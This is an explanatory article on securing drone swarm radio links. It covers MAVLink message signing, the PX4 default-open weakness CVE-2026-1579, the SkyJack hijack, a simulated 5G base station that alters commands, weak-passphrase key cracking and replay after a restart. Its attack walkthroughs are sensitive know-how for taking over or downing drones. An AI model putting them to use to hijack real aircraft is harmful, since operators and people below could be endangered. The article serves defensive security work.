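# Securing communication in drone swarms: encryption, two-way authentication and the risk of losing control

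## What a drone swarm sends by radio and what must be protected

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that carry out one mission together, coordinating by radio with one another and with a small crew on the ground. The crew commands the drones from a ground station, which consists of a computer and a radio. The connection between the station and the drones, called the operator link, carries commands up and status reports down. Swarms inspect infrastructure, search disaster areas, put on light shows and fly military reconnaissance.

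Once the drones are in the air, the crew can control them only by radio. An attacker who can forge radio messages may be able to fly the drones, and just blocking the messages may leave them in the air with nobody in control. The defences come mostly from ordinary computer security, above all encryption and two-way authentication, but they are difficult to apply to drones.

### Fifty drones and one ground station

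On 27 August 2015, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 small fixed-wing drones at once over Camp Roberts in California, in two sub-swarms of 25 (Naval Postgraduate School, *Today at NPS August 2015*, 2015). The flight is a useful example, though more than a decade old, because *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes the radio arrangements in detail. Each aircraft weighed 2.5 kg and consisted almost entirely of hobby parts, with a target cost of $1,000. Two people ran the airborne swarm, one directing its behaviour and the other monitoring the health of the aircraft. Their consoles can count as one ground station.

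For the sizes of the messages a more general source is useful. 3GPP (2023), the body that writes the standards for mobile phone networks, gives these figures for a single drone, leaving out anything that security adds:

| Traffic | Direction | Size and pace |
|---|---|---|
| Command to fly to a waypoint | Ground station to drone | About 100 bytes, at most once a second |
| Direct steering by stick | Ground station to drone | 24 bytes every 40 milliseconds |
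| Status report (waypoint flight) | Drone to ground station | 84–140 bytes, once a second |
| Video | Drone to ground station | 4 Mbit/s at 720p, 9 Mbit/s at 1080p |
| Position and similar data | Drone to nearby drones | 50–1,500 bytes, at least ten times a second |

At these rates, the status reports of all 50 drones total about 56 kbit/s, and a single 720p camera produces about seventy times as much. Nearly all the bytes are therefore video, but most of the danger lies in very short messages. Video still matters because it shows an eavesdropper what the operators are looking at, and a pilot may steer by it when the drone is out of sight.

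Real status streams can carry much more data than the standard assumes. According to ArduPilot, one of the two main open-source autopilot projects, one vehicle sends roughly 3.5 to 4 kilobytes a second, or 59% to 69% of what a common telemetry radio can carry. Fifty vehicles would fill 30 to 35 such radios. Chung and colleagues avoided this by putting the swarm on a shared Wi-Fi network, where every aircraft broadcast its position ten times a second and its status twice. They kept a telemetry radio and a hand-control receiver on each aircraft for debugging and emergencies. An attacker could therefore target three radio links, and securing the Wi-Fi does not protect the other two.

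Commands in this swarm went out as a single broadcast to many or all of the drones, which then negotiated among themselves who would do what. This is efficient, but one forged broadcast can affect the whole swarm if the drones accept it. Position messages need the same scrutiny because they effectively worked as commands too. In formation flight, each follower steered by the position its leader broadcast, and it chose as leader whichever member of its sub-swarm appeared to be flying highest.

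ArduPilot and PX4 both use a message format called MAVLink. According to MAVLink's *Protocol Overview*, status streams name no recipient because several systems usually use the same data, while changes to a mission or to a drone's settings are sent point to point with guaranteed delivery. Any protection for the status streams must therefore be something that many receivers can check.

Software and key updates are less frequent than other traffic but matter most. The 2025 survey *Secure Communication in Drone Networks* warns that an attacker who intercepts an unauthenticated software update can install malicious firmware that stays on the drone. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) rates the result as complete control. Blocking a key update can do as much harm as forging one, because drones that never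 receive the message that a key was stolen will keep accepting that key.

### Three layouts and where an attacker can stand

The simplest layout links every drone directly to the ground station. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025) notes that the drones must then stay within the station's range, and that the whole system fails if the station does. The shared radio channel also becomes congested as drones are added, a limit that *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) discusses alongside a centralised system that flew up to 49 miniature quadcopters. An eavesdropper near the ground station can receive both sides of most exchanges. To inject a command, an attacker needs a transmitter within range of a drone, and it could be in many places because a drone at altitude has a clear line of sight to a large area of ground.

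In a second arrangement, one leader drone holds the long link to the ground and relays messages for the rest. An attacker can listen or transmit on that link or on the short links between the leader and its followers. The leader itself is the larger worry because every command passes through it. Whoever controls it can read, change or withhold all of the commands, unless they are protected the whole way from the ground station to each follower.

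A mesh network has no fixed base, and drones relay one another's messages. In the mesh design of *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026), the links change as the drones move, and no drone has complete information about the swarm. The main advantage of a mesh is that losing one drone need not cut off the others. But an attacker can target any drone within radio range instead of having to get near the ground station or the leader, and any relay on the path can drop or alter the messages it forwards. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) warns that without robust authentication and integrity checks, one compromised drone can disrupt the entire swarm.

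Real systems mix these layouts. *Coverage-Preserving Self-Healing in Partially Observable 3D UAV Swarm Networks* (2026) describes a network that combines short-range links between drones with a low-rate, long-range control channel to the ground station. During an attack, the long-range channel carries only basic state information and updates to the drones' control model. This is meant to protect sensitive location data by not transmitting it.

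### Interruption, interception, tampering

Attacks on this traffic fall into three classes. Interruption harms availability by stopping messages from arriving. Its simplest form is jamming, which drowns out a signal with deliberate radio noise. Interception harms confidentiality, because the attacker reads messages meant for others. Tampering, which means changing messages or inserting false ones, harms integrity, the assurance that what arrives is what the sender sent.

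Encrypting the radio link does not protect information that is captured elsewhere in the system. Shrestha and colleagues describe how, in 2011, a virus that had arrived on removable drives at Creech Air Force Base recorded the keystrokes of pilots flying Predator and Reaper drones.

A fourth property, authenticity, is the assurance that a message, such as the command "land now", comes from its stated sender. Encryption alone does not guarantee this, although people often assume it does.

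Suppose all 50 drones encrypt everything with one shared secret key. An attacker captures a drone, extracts the key and broadcasts an encrypted "land now". No outsider can read the forged message, and every drone decrypts it correctly, even though the operators never sent it. Shelby (2026), in *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT*, finds this gap in Meshtastic, an open-source mesh radio system with strong encryption and one key for each channel. A device that joins a channel proves only that it knows the key, not which device it is.

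If the ground station sends "land now" in plain text with a digital signature, anyone with a receiver can read the command, but only the ground station can produce the signature. In the United States and the European Union, drones must broadcast their identity and position in flight under rules known as Remote ID. These broadcasts should also be signed but not encrypted, since encryption would defeat their purpose. Shelby notes that most implementations send them in clear text with no authentication, which makes them trivial to fake. *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification* (Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz, 2024) specifies signatures for them.

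Authenticating a "land now" command is important, but keeping it secret has little value because anyone watching will see the drones land. A signature alone does not prevent a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine "land now" and sends it again the next day, because the signature is still valid.

### Keys, tags, signatures and certificates

In secret-key cryptography both sides hold the same key. It is fast and suits small processors. Besides encrypting, the key can produce an authentication tag, a short value computed from the message and the key. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, use this form in a command system they built for military drones:

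m = (type, payload, T, HMAC_K(type ‖ payload ‖ T))

HMAC is a standard method for computing tags, K is the secret key, T is the time of sending, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. If anyone changes the payload or the time, the tag no longer matches. The receiver also discards duplicates and anything outside a 400-millisecond window to guard against replays. Authenticated encryption both hides a message and reveals any change to it.

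Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so if all 50 drones hold the key, any of them can issue orders in the operators' name. Public-key cryptography removes this weakness. Each party keeps a private key secret and can give the matching public key to anyone. The ground station uses its private key to add a digital signature to each order, and the drones use its public key to check the signature, but they can't forge one with it. Signatures take more computing than tags and are longer, typically about 64 bytes compared with the 16 that Rebolo and colleagues use for a tag.

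Designers therefore tend to use public keys at the start of a communication session and secret keys afterwards. Each side combines its own private key with the other's public key, which gives both the same secret without sending it by radio. Both then use this secret to derive a session key, a temporary secret key for that session only.

A public key alone does not show whose it is. A certificate is a statement that the key belongs to a named device or person, signed by a certificate authority, a body that every member of the system trusts. A drone that stores the authority's public key before takeoff can check any certificate in flight without contacting a server. However, it cannot tell on its own whether the authority has since revoked (withdrawn) the certificate.

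### What makes drones harder to protect

Much of the literature starts from the premise that drones have small processors. *Secure Communication in Drone Networks* calls full versions of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, impractical for real-time flight, which seems too broad a claim. A $1,000 drone in 2015 carried a computer about as powerful as a smartphone of that time, and Rebolo and colleagues conclude from earlier tests that modern encryption is feasible on commercial drones, though it uses measurable computing power and airtime. Their system uses TLS, but they tested it on laptops and a tablet, so their results don't show whether TLS would work on the smallest drones.

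The radio is often the tighter limit. Shelby gives data rates of 19.2 to 250 kbit/s for the usual MAVLink radios. Rebolo and colleagues measured 3.8 to 5.0 kbit/s on a military tactical radio, with a round-trip time of nearly a second. Opening an authenticated session between commander and ground station took about 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi and 16 seconds over the tactical radio. The type, time and tag in Rebolo and colleagues' message format take up 25 bytes, which would more than double the size of a 24-byte steering command.

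Radio links also lose messages, some far more than others. Before launch, Chung and colleagues' aircraft mostly received six to ten of the ten position messages that each neighbour sent per second. When 25 aircraft were flying and the rest were waiting on the ground, almost no messages passed between the two groups. If a new key had been broadcast then, some aircraft could have switched to it while others kept using the old one.

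A swarm's membership also changes. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes drones that join, leave and switch roles as the task requires. Membership changed even in the tightly planned flight of 2015, when the team prepared 68 aircraft, withdrew one that had a problem in the air, and launched a spare. Shelby points out that common security frameworks assume a steady connection to a central system that decides whom to trust, and a drone beyond coverage has no such connection. The drones may therefore have no server with which to check these changes.

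An enemy can also capture a drone with its keys on board. Rebolo and colleagues assume that any machine in the field can be seized and its keys extracted, except the commander's terminal and the certificate authority, which stays offline. Wang and colleagues add that a compromised drone may behave normally for a while before it does harm.

### Takeover and loss of control

Under 3GPP's definition, several controllers may be able to command a drone, but only one is in control at any given time. The specification does not cover how to guarantee which one that is, although much of drone security concerns this problem.

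In a takeover, the drone obeys an attacker's commands instead of the operator's. Loss of control includes every takeover while it lasts, but also the many cases where neither the operator nor an attacker can direct or stop the drone. *Integrated Sensing, Communication, Computing, and Control Meets UAV Swarms in 6G* (2025) likewise separates false commands sent by an impersonated control station from jamming that keeps real commands from arriving. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) cites a show in Hong Kong where jamming brought down 46 drones and did about HK$1 million of damage, without anyone taking over the drones. The jamming affected the GPS signals they navigated by, not the operator link, but the operators still lost control.

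A broken link also takes time to detect. Under MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, each system announces itself regularly, typically once a second over a telemetry radio, and treats another as disconnected after four or five missed announcements. A drone flying at 18 metres per second, the speed of the 2015 aircraft, covers 70 to 90 metres in that time.

Protecting a drone against takeover can make its operators more likely to lose control of it. A drone that rejects every command without a valid tag is much harder to take over, but it will also reject its own operators' commands if their key has expired or its clock has drifted outside the 400-millisecond window.

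## How an attack on the link becomes control of a drone

When an operator sends a drone to a new point on the map, the ground station encodes the command as a short message, and software on the drone converts the message into motor speeds. To take over the drone, an attacker has to insert their own message into this chain or change an existing one. Whether the attack succeeds depends almost entirely on the checks near the start of the chain, because the later stages carry out commands without checking who sent them.

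### From a point on the map to the motors

In *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*, Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026) traced the path of a command through ArduPilot by reading its source code and running it in simulation. The ground station puts the new target in a MAVLink message and sends it by telemetry radio. A receiver on the drone passes the bytes to the flight controller, the small computer that runs the autopilot. The autopilot reads the message and passes it to the code for the current flight mode. In Guided mode the drone flies to points it receives by radio, in Auto mode it follows a stored mission, and in Loiter mode it holds its position.

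The mode code produces a target position, and from there on the problem is ordinary control engineering. The autopilot estimates where the drone is by combining readings from GPS, accelerometers, gyroscopes, a barometer and a compass. It then computes the error:

e(t) = target(t) − measurement(t)

A controller turns this error into a correction:

f(t) = k_P·e(t) + k_I·Σe(i)·Δt + k_D·(e(t) − e(t−1))/Δt + k_F·target(t)

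The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The last term helps the drone anticipate a planned path. The k values are tuning constants. Four controllers of roughly this kind work in sequence. The position error gives a desired velocity, and the velocity error gives an acceleration, which a multicopter achieves by leaning. The error in the lean angle gives a rate of rotation, and the error in that rate gives the torque, which a final step divides among the motors. The position controller runs up to 50 times a second and the innermost ones about 400 times, so a command that the autopilot accepts can change the motor speeds within a few hundredths of a second.

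Suppose an operator orders a hovering drone to fly 100 metres north. The error is (100, 0), in metres north and east. If an attacker's message sets the target 100 metres east instead, the error is (0, 100), and the controllers reduce it just as accurately because their equations don't include the sender. Konapalli and colleagues likewise write that drone controllers typically assume their commands and sensor readings are trustworthy.

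| Point on the path | What the drone can check there | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Radio receiver | Whether the signal comes from a paired radio or one that holds the link's key | What happened to the message before it reached that radio |
| Message reader, checksum | Whether interference has damaged the message | Who sent it, since anyone can compute a checksum |
| Message reader, authentication tag (if switched on) | Whether a holder of the key made the message and nobody has altered it since | Which holder of the key made it |
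| Flight mode | Whether the command is allowed in the drone's present state | Who sent it |
| Position estimate | Whether the sensors roughly agree | Whether a slow drift in the GPS position is real |
| Control loops | Whether the motion is within set limits | Whether the operators wanted it |

The limits in the last row cap acceleration, lean angle and turning speed to protect the aircraft from damage, but they do little against an attacker who wants to fly it away intact. A MAVLink message can also change these limits. Konapalli and colleagues describe how a message the drone accepts could alter its tuning constants until it becomes unstable, or raise the thresholds at which it falls back to a safe mode. They derived these possibilities from the code and left evaluating them to future work, so it is not clear how well each would work in flight.

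Safety functions are unlikely to detect a takeover either. ArduPilot declares a crash only when several conditions have all held for two seconds, one of which is that the thrust points more than 30 degrees away from the direction the controller commands. A drone that flies smoothly to the wrong place doesn't meet that condition. The lost-link procedure may also not start, because an attacker who can forge commands can also forge the regular messages that show a ground station is present.

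### Commands from anyone

On a drone that runs PX4 with its default settings, the message reader checks messages only for damage. According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, anyone who can get messages to the drone can change its flight settings, replace its mission, start or stop its motors, delete its files, reboot it or end the flight in a crash. These are all standard functions that ground stations use, and on an unsecured link the drone can't tell a legitimate ground station from any other sender. A forged status report with a false battery reading may also trigger an emergency landing.

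Replacing the mission is a takeover, while stopping the motors in flight ends control for everybody.

MAVLink can carry a shell session, in which a person types instructions directly to the drone's operating system. Developers find this useful, but an attacker on an unsecured link can use it to get into the computer that flies the drone, which gives them more control than any flight command does.

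The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this weakness on 31 March 2026 as CVE-2026-1579, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), Dolev Aviv of the company Cyviation reported it, and CISA rated it 9.8 out of 10, or "critical", under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), shows 9.3. That score also comes from CISA and differs because it uses version 4.0 of the scale.

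The score of 9.8 is based on an attacker who can easily reach the drone over a network, without an account or a mistake by a user. This fits a drone whose MAVLink port is open to the internet or to other customers of a mobile network. If a drone's only link is a short-range radio, the attacker first has to come within range, so 9.8 probably overstates the danger. Once the attacker is in range, though, the rest of the attack is no harder than it would be over a network.

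The CVE describes a documented default setting, not a programming error. PX4 says it leaves the links open by default intentionally, for development and testing, and that whoever builds a product from its software is responsible for securing them. But the default applies to every drone whose builder never read the guide, and CISA lists emergency services, transport and the defence industry among the affected sectors. The problem is also wider than the CVE, which names only PX4. Konapalli and colleagues, who worked on ArduPilot, note that the first version of MAVLink has no authentication, and that in the second version it is optional and often disabled.

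PX4 recommends switching on MAVLink 2 message signing for every link except USB. Signing adds an authentication tag made with a shared secret key, rather than a true digital signature, and the drone then rejects nearly all messages without a valid tag. As an alternative, PX4's guide accepts carrying MAVLink inside a radio link or private network that has its own authenticated encryption.

CISA knew of no attacks using the weakness when it published the advisory. Its assessment in MITRE's catalogue record, *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), lists exploitation as "none" but rates the technical impact as total and the attack as automatable. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), a security company's tracking page, still showed no reported exploitation at the end of October. This is only mildly reassuring, because such trackers depend on published reports, attack tools and traffic to their own sensors. A radio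 attack on a single drone in a field might leave no trace in any of these, and the drone's owner could easily mistake it for a malfunction.

### A stranger in the operator's place

Some drones accept commands from only one controller at a time. This stops a second person from interfering while the first is connected, but it doesn't establish who the first person is.

The classic demonstration is SkyJack, which the security researcher Samy Kamkar published in December 2013. It was a Parrot AR.Drone 2, a consumer quadcopter, carrying a small computer that searched for other Parrot drones nearby. Owners flew these drones from a phone or tablet over Wi-Fi, with no authentication or encryption. The only safeguard was that a drone refused a second pilot while its owner was connected. SkyJack forced the owner's device off the Wi-Fi and connected as the pilot, which gave Kamkar the controls and the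 camera feed. According to Kamkar, it could command several captured drones at once.

In the SkyJack attack, the drone did not require proof that the pilot who connected after the interruption was the same one as before. SkyJack is a 2013 demonstration on a cheap toy, so it does not show how well today's drones resist attack. A modern system can still have the same gap, even if it signs its messages.

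A new PX4 drone has no signing key, so it can't verify who sets the first one. Anyone who can reach one of its links can therefore set the key before the owner does. The drone then obeys that person's ground station and rejects the owner's. The owner can't undo this by sending a message, because changing the key requires a message signed with the current one. Instead, the owner has to remove the memory card and delete the key file, or reload the software through a port on the circuit board.

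According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot won't set or change keys while the drone is armed (its motors are enabled), so the lockout can't begin in flight. PX4 advises owners to set the first key over a trusted connection, such as a USB cable, before exposing the drone to an untrusted link. For a swarm of 50, that means plugging in every drone, and if the builder skips one, whoever connects to it first can set its key.

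The 3GPP standards for mobile networks include procedures for deciding which controller may pair with which drone. These can stop a stranger from registering as the operator, but they do not cover checking the commands that later pass between the controller and the drone.

### A genuine command, altered on the way

In the third route, the real operator sends a real command, and an attacker between the ground station and the drone changes it.

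*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari et al., 2026) describes an early demonstration by Rodday and colleagues on a small drone that relied on WEP, an old Wi-Fi encryption scheme that is easy to break. After breaking it, the researchers could place themselves between the pilot and the drone and insert malicious commands. Better encryption would have been enough to prevent this attack, but it helps less when the attacker controls a point where the encryption ends.

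*When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation over 5G. Operators increasingly use mobile networks to fly drones farther than short-range radios can reach. A 5G drone encrypts what it sends by radio, but the base station decrypts the data before packing it into a tunnel to the core, the central part of the network that routes traffic. Between these two steps, the MAVLink message is unencrypted. The same applies to commands from a ground station that is also on 5G.

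The researchers built the whole network in software on one computer. Open5GS, an open-source 5G core, handled the routing, and UERANSIM simulated the base stations and the devices connected to them. Python scripts acting as the drone and the ground station exchanged MAVLink messages. The drone and the ground station used different base stations, both of which the core trusted. The attacker fully controlled the ground station's base station, so every command to the drone passed through it.

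The attacker's software tracked the drone's reported position and monitored the link for navigation commands. When one arrived, the software replaced its target with a displacement chosen by the attacker and forwarded the altered command, which the drone followed. The attacker had not broken any radio encryption, the tunnel stayed up, and the session appeared normal at the ground station.

"Normal" here describes the health of the connection, which is what many operators would look at first. Sonaglio and colleagues describe changing the commands but not the position reports that the drone sends back. An operator who compared the drone's track with the ordered route might therefore notice something wrong, though perhaps too late to do much about it. An attacker at the same point could presumably falsify the reports as well.

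The researchers then applied IPsec, a standard way to encrypt and authenticate network traffic, between the base station and the core. It did not stop the attack, because the attacker changed each command before IPsec protected it. 5G also has an optional integrity check for user data, which operators often leave off to save computing power. The researchers did not test this check, but they expect it to fail for the same reason.

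The second defence, MAVLink message signing between the ground station and the drone, worked because the base station did not hold the key. It could not make a valid tag for an altered command, and the drone accepted only commands that the ground station had signed. To test whether signing delayed commands, the team made three five-minute runs with it and three without. Commands took about 19 to 20 milliseconds to arrive in both cases.

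That result holds for a fast simulated network and may not carry over to a slow radio. Signing adds 13 bytes to each message, which would take about 27 milliseconds to send at 3.8 kbit/s, the slowest tactical radio setting that Rebolo and colleagues measured. That is short compared with a round trip of nearly a second, but if messages are frequent, the extra bytes take up capacity that is scarce on such a radio.

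Signing also depends on the clocks being set correctly. When the researchers set the ground station's clock to 1 January 2020, the drone rejected its commands, even though the key was correct. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, a receiver must prevent replay by rejecting any signed message whose timestamp is more than one minute behind its own clock. Sonaglio and colleagues treat this as a practical constraint, which seems right, but operators who use signing need to check the clocks before takeoff.

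The experiment used no real radio or flight controller, and the "hijacked" drone was a program that reported positions. The researchers also assumed control of the base station from the start. They examined a commercial Nokia core in their laboratory and found that an ordinary connected device could see intermediate network equipment with open login and web services. That makes a break-in more plausible, but they did not attempt one, and they say that compromising a base station is not trivial. Even so, it is hard to dispute that an attacker who controls a machine holding an unencrypted command can alter that command if the drone has no way to detect changes.

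The team's two other experiments, on congestion and on handover between base stations, made control unreliable or cut it off without any takeover.

A leader or relay drone in a swarm is in the same position as the base station. If each hop is encrypted separately and each relay decrypts and re-encrypts what it forwards, every relay can do what the base station did here. Sonaglio and colleagues point out that 3GPP leaves protection of the commands themselves to the drone's supplier or the company that provides its traffic services.

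### Takeovers by police

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence of takeovers comes from police work. According to *At World Cup stadiums, there will be zero tolerance for drones* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the FBI has spent seven years acquiring technology to identify drones and take control of them, and authorities already use it at major events. Until December 2025, only some federal agencies had the power to take over or shoot down threatening drones. Congress then extended it to state and local police. Police prefer electronic methods because a drone they shoot down may fall on a crowd.

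The football World Cup in the summer of 2026 was the largest test of these powers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's press release *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) puts the number of drones seized in the 11 American host cities at more than 700. The release gives no breakdown by method, so the figure does not show how many of these were takeovers. In it, the transportation secretary speaks of "seizing" the drones, while the director of the FBI speaks of having taken them down, which could describe quite different events.

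Flying (2026), an aviation magazine, describes counter-drone equipment that ranged from nets to devices that take over a drone's radio signal. According to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026), police in Kansas City had hand-held jammers, and early in the tournament the FBI had detected 22 drones in the city's no-fly zones and seized 16. A jammed drone may land, and police can then seize it without ever having controlled it. The venues also had teams on the ground, and an officer who finds the pilot can seize the drone without using any radio equipment.

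DroneDJ's *How police quietly took control of rogue World Cup drones* (2026) comes closest to a direct account of a drone takeover. It reports that more than 20 public safety agencies used EnforceAir, a system made by D-Fend Solutions, and its headline says police took control of the drones. But DroneDJ is a trade site writing about a vendor's product, and the number of agencies doesn't show how many drones the system took over.

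The police accounts show only that authorities have working takeover equipment and use it, and that some unknown share of the 700 seizures involved it. Unless the manufacturer has provided a way in, such equipment can work only if the drone accepts a stranger as its operator. None of the accounts describes a takeover of a coordinated swarm, or of a drone known to authenticate every command, so they are weak evidence about how well such a system would resist one.

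### Claims from war

Wartime claims are harder to check because armies have reason to hide that they can take over enemy drones, or to pretend that they can.

In July 2026, the Russian state outlet Vesti published Теляшев (2026), *Боец РФ внедрился в систему украинского БПЛА в режиме реального времени* ("Russian soldier penetrated a Ukrainian drone's system in real time"), which relays an account by the war correspondent Alexander Sladkov. The article presents the event as a break-in to the drone, but Sladkov describes a soldier watching through an approaching drone's camera, as an invisible passenger. That is interception of the video link, which could be very useful to the soldier but does not let him influence where the drone flies. The only evidence for it is Sladkov's word.

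The most famous case dates from December 2011, when Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone. Iranian officials said their electronic warfare forces had captured it. American officials acknowledged losing the aircraft but blamed a malfunction. An Iranian engineer told an American newspaper that his side had jammed the drone's link and then fed it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base.

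The aircraft's condition is consistent with a landing that Iran arranged, but an automatic aircraft that loses its link may also come down without being destroyed. Neither government has published flight data or other technical evidence that would let outsiders decide between these explanations. Iran's possession of the drone does show that the United States lost control of it, which the American government concedes.

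If the engineer's story is true, the RQ-170 would have carried out its own instructions correctly but using a false position. This fits none of the three routes above, because nobody would have forged an operator's command, replaced the operator on the link or altered a message on the way. Authenticating the operator link would therefore not have prevented it.

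## Authenticating and encrypting each message

MAVLink message signing, which stopped the altered commands in the 5G experiment, adds 13 bytes to the end of each message. The sender also sets a bit in the header that marks the message as signed, and software that doesn't support signing has to drop it. MAVLink's specification lays out the 13 bytes as follows:

| Bytes | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
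| 1 | Link number | Tells apart two connections between the same systems, such as Wi-Fi and a telemetry radio |
| 2–7 | Timestamp | Counts units of 10 microseconds since 1 January 2015 |
| 8–13 | Authentication tag, 48 bits | Shows that a holder of the key made the message and that nobody has changed it |

The sender computes the tag like this:

tag = sha256_48(secret_key + header + payload + CRC + link-ID + timestamp)

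The + means joining the pieces end to end, and the CRC is the ordinary checksum against radio interference. SHA-256 is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Changing one bit of the input changes about half of the output bits. The sender keeps the first 48 bits of the output. The secret key is 32 bytes long.

A receiver discards a signed message if any of these holds:

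- The tag differs from the one the receiver computes itself.
- The timestamp is older than that of the previous message from the same sender on the same link.
- The timestamp is more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock.

There is no limit on how far a message's timestamp can be ahead of the receiver's clock. If a correctly signed message is ahead, the receiver moves its clock forward to match. This helps a drone with a slow clock, but one key holder with a clock set years ahead can move the others' clocks years ahead too.

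Some papers, including Shelby's, call this tag HMAC-SHA256. It is actually a plain hash. HMAC, which Rebolo and colleagues use, hashes twice:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is the hash function, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ipad and opad are fixed patterns. The second pass stops an attacker from extending a message. The full output of SHA-256 is also its internal state after the last block of input, so without a second pass, anyone who sees the hash of a key and a message can continue the calculation and get a valid hash for a longer message. MAVLink has no second pass, but it sends only 48 of the 256 bits, so an attacker lacks most of the state. The difference matters more to programmers, because software that computes a true HMAC here will produce tags that other MAVLink systems reject.

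### Guessing the tag or the key

A 48-bit tag has 2^48 possible values, about 281 trillion. At 1,000 random guesses a second, an attacker would need about 8,900 years on average to get one forged message accepted. That rate is close to the limit for a telemetry radio, because sending 1,000 of the shortest signed messages each second takes about 200 kbit/s. Over a fast network connection, a drone might receive a million guesses a second, which would reduce the average to about nine years. That is still far longer than any flight, but a 48-bit tag leaves less margin than the 128-bit tag that Rebolo and colleagues use.

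A weak key is a much bigger problem. The specification allows a ground station to make the key by running a typed passphrase through SHA-256. The key is always 32 bytes long, but there are only as many possible keys as there are plausible passphrases. Someone who has recorded a signed message can test passphrases on their own computer, where the drone cannot limit how fast they guess. At a billion guesses a second, a reasonable assumption for a graphics card, trying every passphrase of eight lower-case letters takes about three and a half minutes.

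In *Some Vulnerabilities about MAVLink Protocol v2.0*, posted to MAVLink's mailing list, Du (2024) reported that simple passphrases were easy to find in this way. Peter Barker, replying for ArduPilot, called a poor passphrase an operator error but conceded that the documentation may not stress enough how vital a strong one is. Operators can easily avoid the error by having a ground station generate 32 random bytes and send them to each drone over a cable, as MAVLink recommends.

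### Replays and restarts

The timestamp stops the simplest replays, because a recorded "land now" command is older than the last message the drone accepted. The link number extends this protection to drones with several radios. If an attacker records a message on one link and sends it on another, the message still carries the original link's number, so the receiver checks the timestamp against the record for that link. This works only if all the receiver's links share one set of records.

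According to MAVLink's programming guide *C Message Signing (mavgen)*, the standard C library keeps records for only 16 streams by default, each a combination of sender and link, and rejects any more. In a swarm of 50 drones, a ground station using this default would discard signed status reports from at least 34. The guide suggests raising the limit for ground stations.

Disconnecting a drone's battery to turn it off can weaken replay protection. The specification asks each system to save its timestamp regularly, ideally at least once a minute. PX4 saves it when someone sets a key and during an orderly shutdown, but according to PX4's signing documentation, most people disconnect the battery instead. At the next start, the saved timestamp typically dates from the day someone last set the key.

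Suppose the operators set a key on Monday, an eavesdropper records a signed "land now" command on Wednesday, and the drone restarts on Friday with no other source of time. Its clock shows Monday. Wednesday's command has a correct tag and isn't older than the clock, and the drone has lost its record of earlier messages, so the command passes every check. Under the specification, this vulnerability should end once the drone gets the time from GPS or receives a fresh signed message from the ground station. That may take only seconds if the station is already transmitting, but it will take longer if GPS is unavailable and the operator link is down.

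The same rules also reject some genuine messages. In a mesh network, two messages may take different routes and arrive in the wrong order, and the receiver then discards the one that was sent first. The ArduPilot forum thread *Dropping signed packets on transports that don't guarantee packet order* proposes accepting messages up to 10 seconds late, but a reply recommends keeping the strict rule on radio links. Rebolo and colleagues' 400-millisecond window allows messages to arrive in the wrong order, but in their tests one message took about 400 milliseconds to cross the tactical radio link, which leaves almost no room for further delay.

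Some implementations may not follow the rules. Du also reported that ArduPilot, running in simulation, accepted signed messages with arbitrary timestamps. Barker replied that the test had used a port that the simulator treats as a USB cable, where ArduPilot deliberately skips the checks. Du repeated the test on a port that should enforce them and got the same result. A month later, Barker wrote that it might be a known problem in the MAVLink library and that he had asked a colleague to look into it. The thread ends there, so anyone who relies on replay protection should probably test it on the version they fly.

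### What signing leaves open

Signed messages remain readable, which for a military or police swarm may be as damaging as a forged command.

PX4 also accepts some unsigned messages after signing is on. On every link, it accepts heartbeats, which announce that a system is present, and radio status reports, because some equipment that sends them can't sign. An attacker might therefore forge heartbeats to delay the lost-link procedure. PX4 accepts unsigned warnings about nearby aircraft only on links that the builder has set aside for a traffic receiver. If it accepted them on every link, an attacker could make the drone avoid aircraft that don't exist.

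The two main autopilots also handle USB differently. According to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*, ArduPilot does not require signatures over USB, so an owner who has lost the key can regain access with a cable, but so can anyone else who can plug one in. PX4 requires signatures over USB.

The biggest limitation is that the tag doesn't prove which key holder sent a message. The key is the only secret used to compute the tag, and the sender's identity is just a number in the header. A camera on the drone that has the key can write the ground station's number into the header and compute the same tag the ground station would, so no receiver can tell the two messages apart. PX4 uses a single key for the ground station, the autopilot and every camera or extra computer that communicates with it. In a swarm that shares one key, any drone can pose as the operator in the same way.

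A separate key for each drone would limit this, and the protocol allows an implementation to store several keys. But a drone cannot verify a tag made with another drone's key, so the ground station would have to sign and send a broadcast command 50 times.

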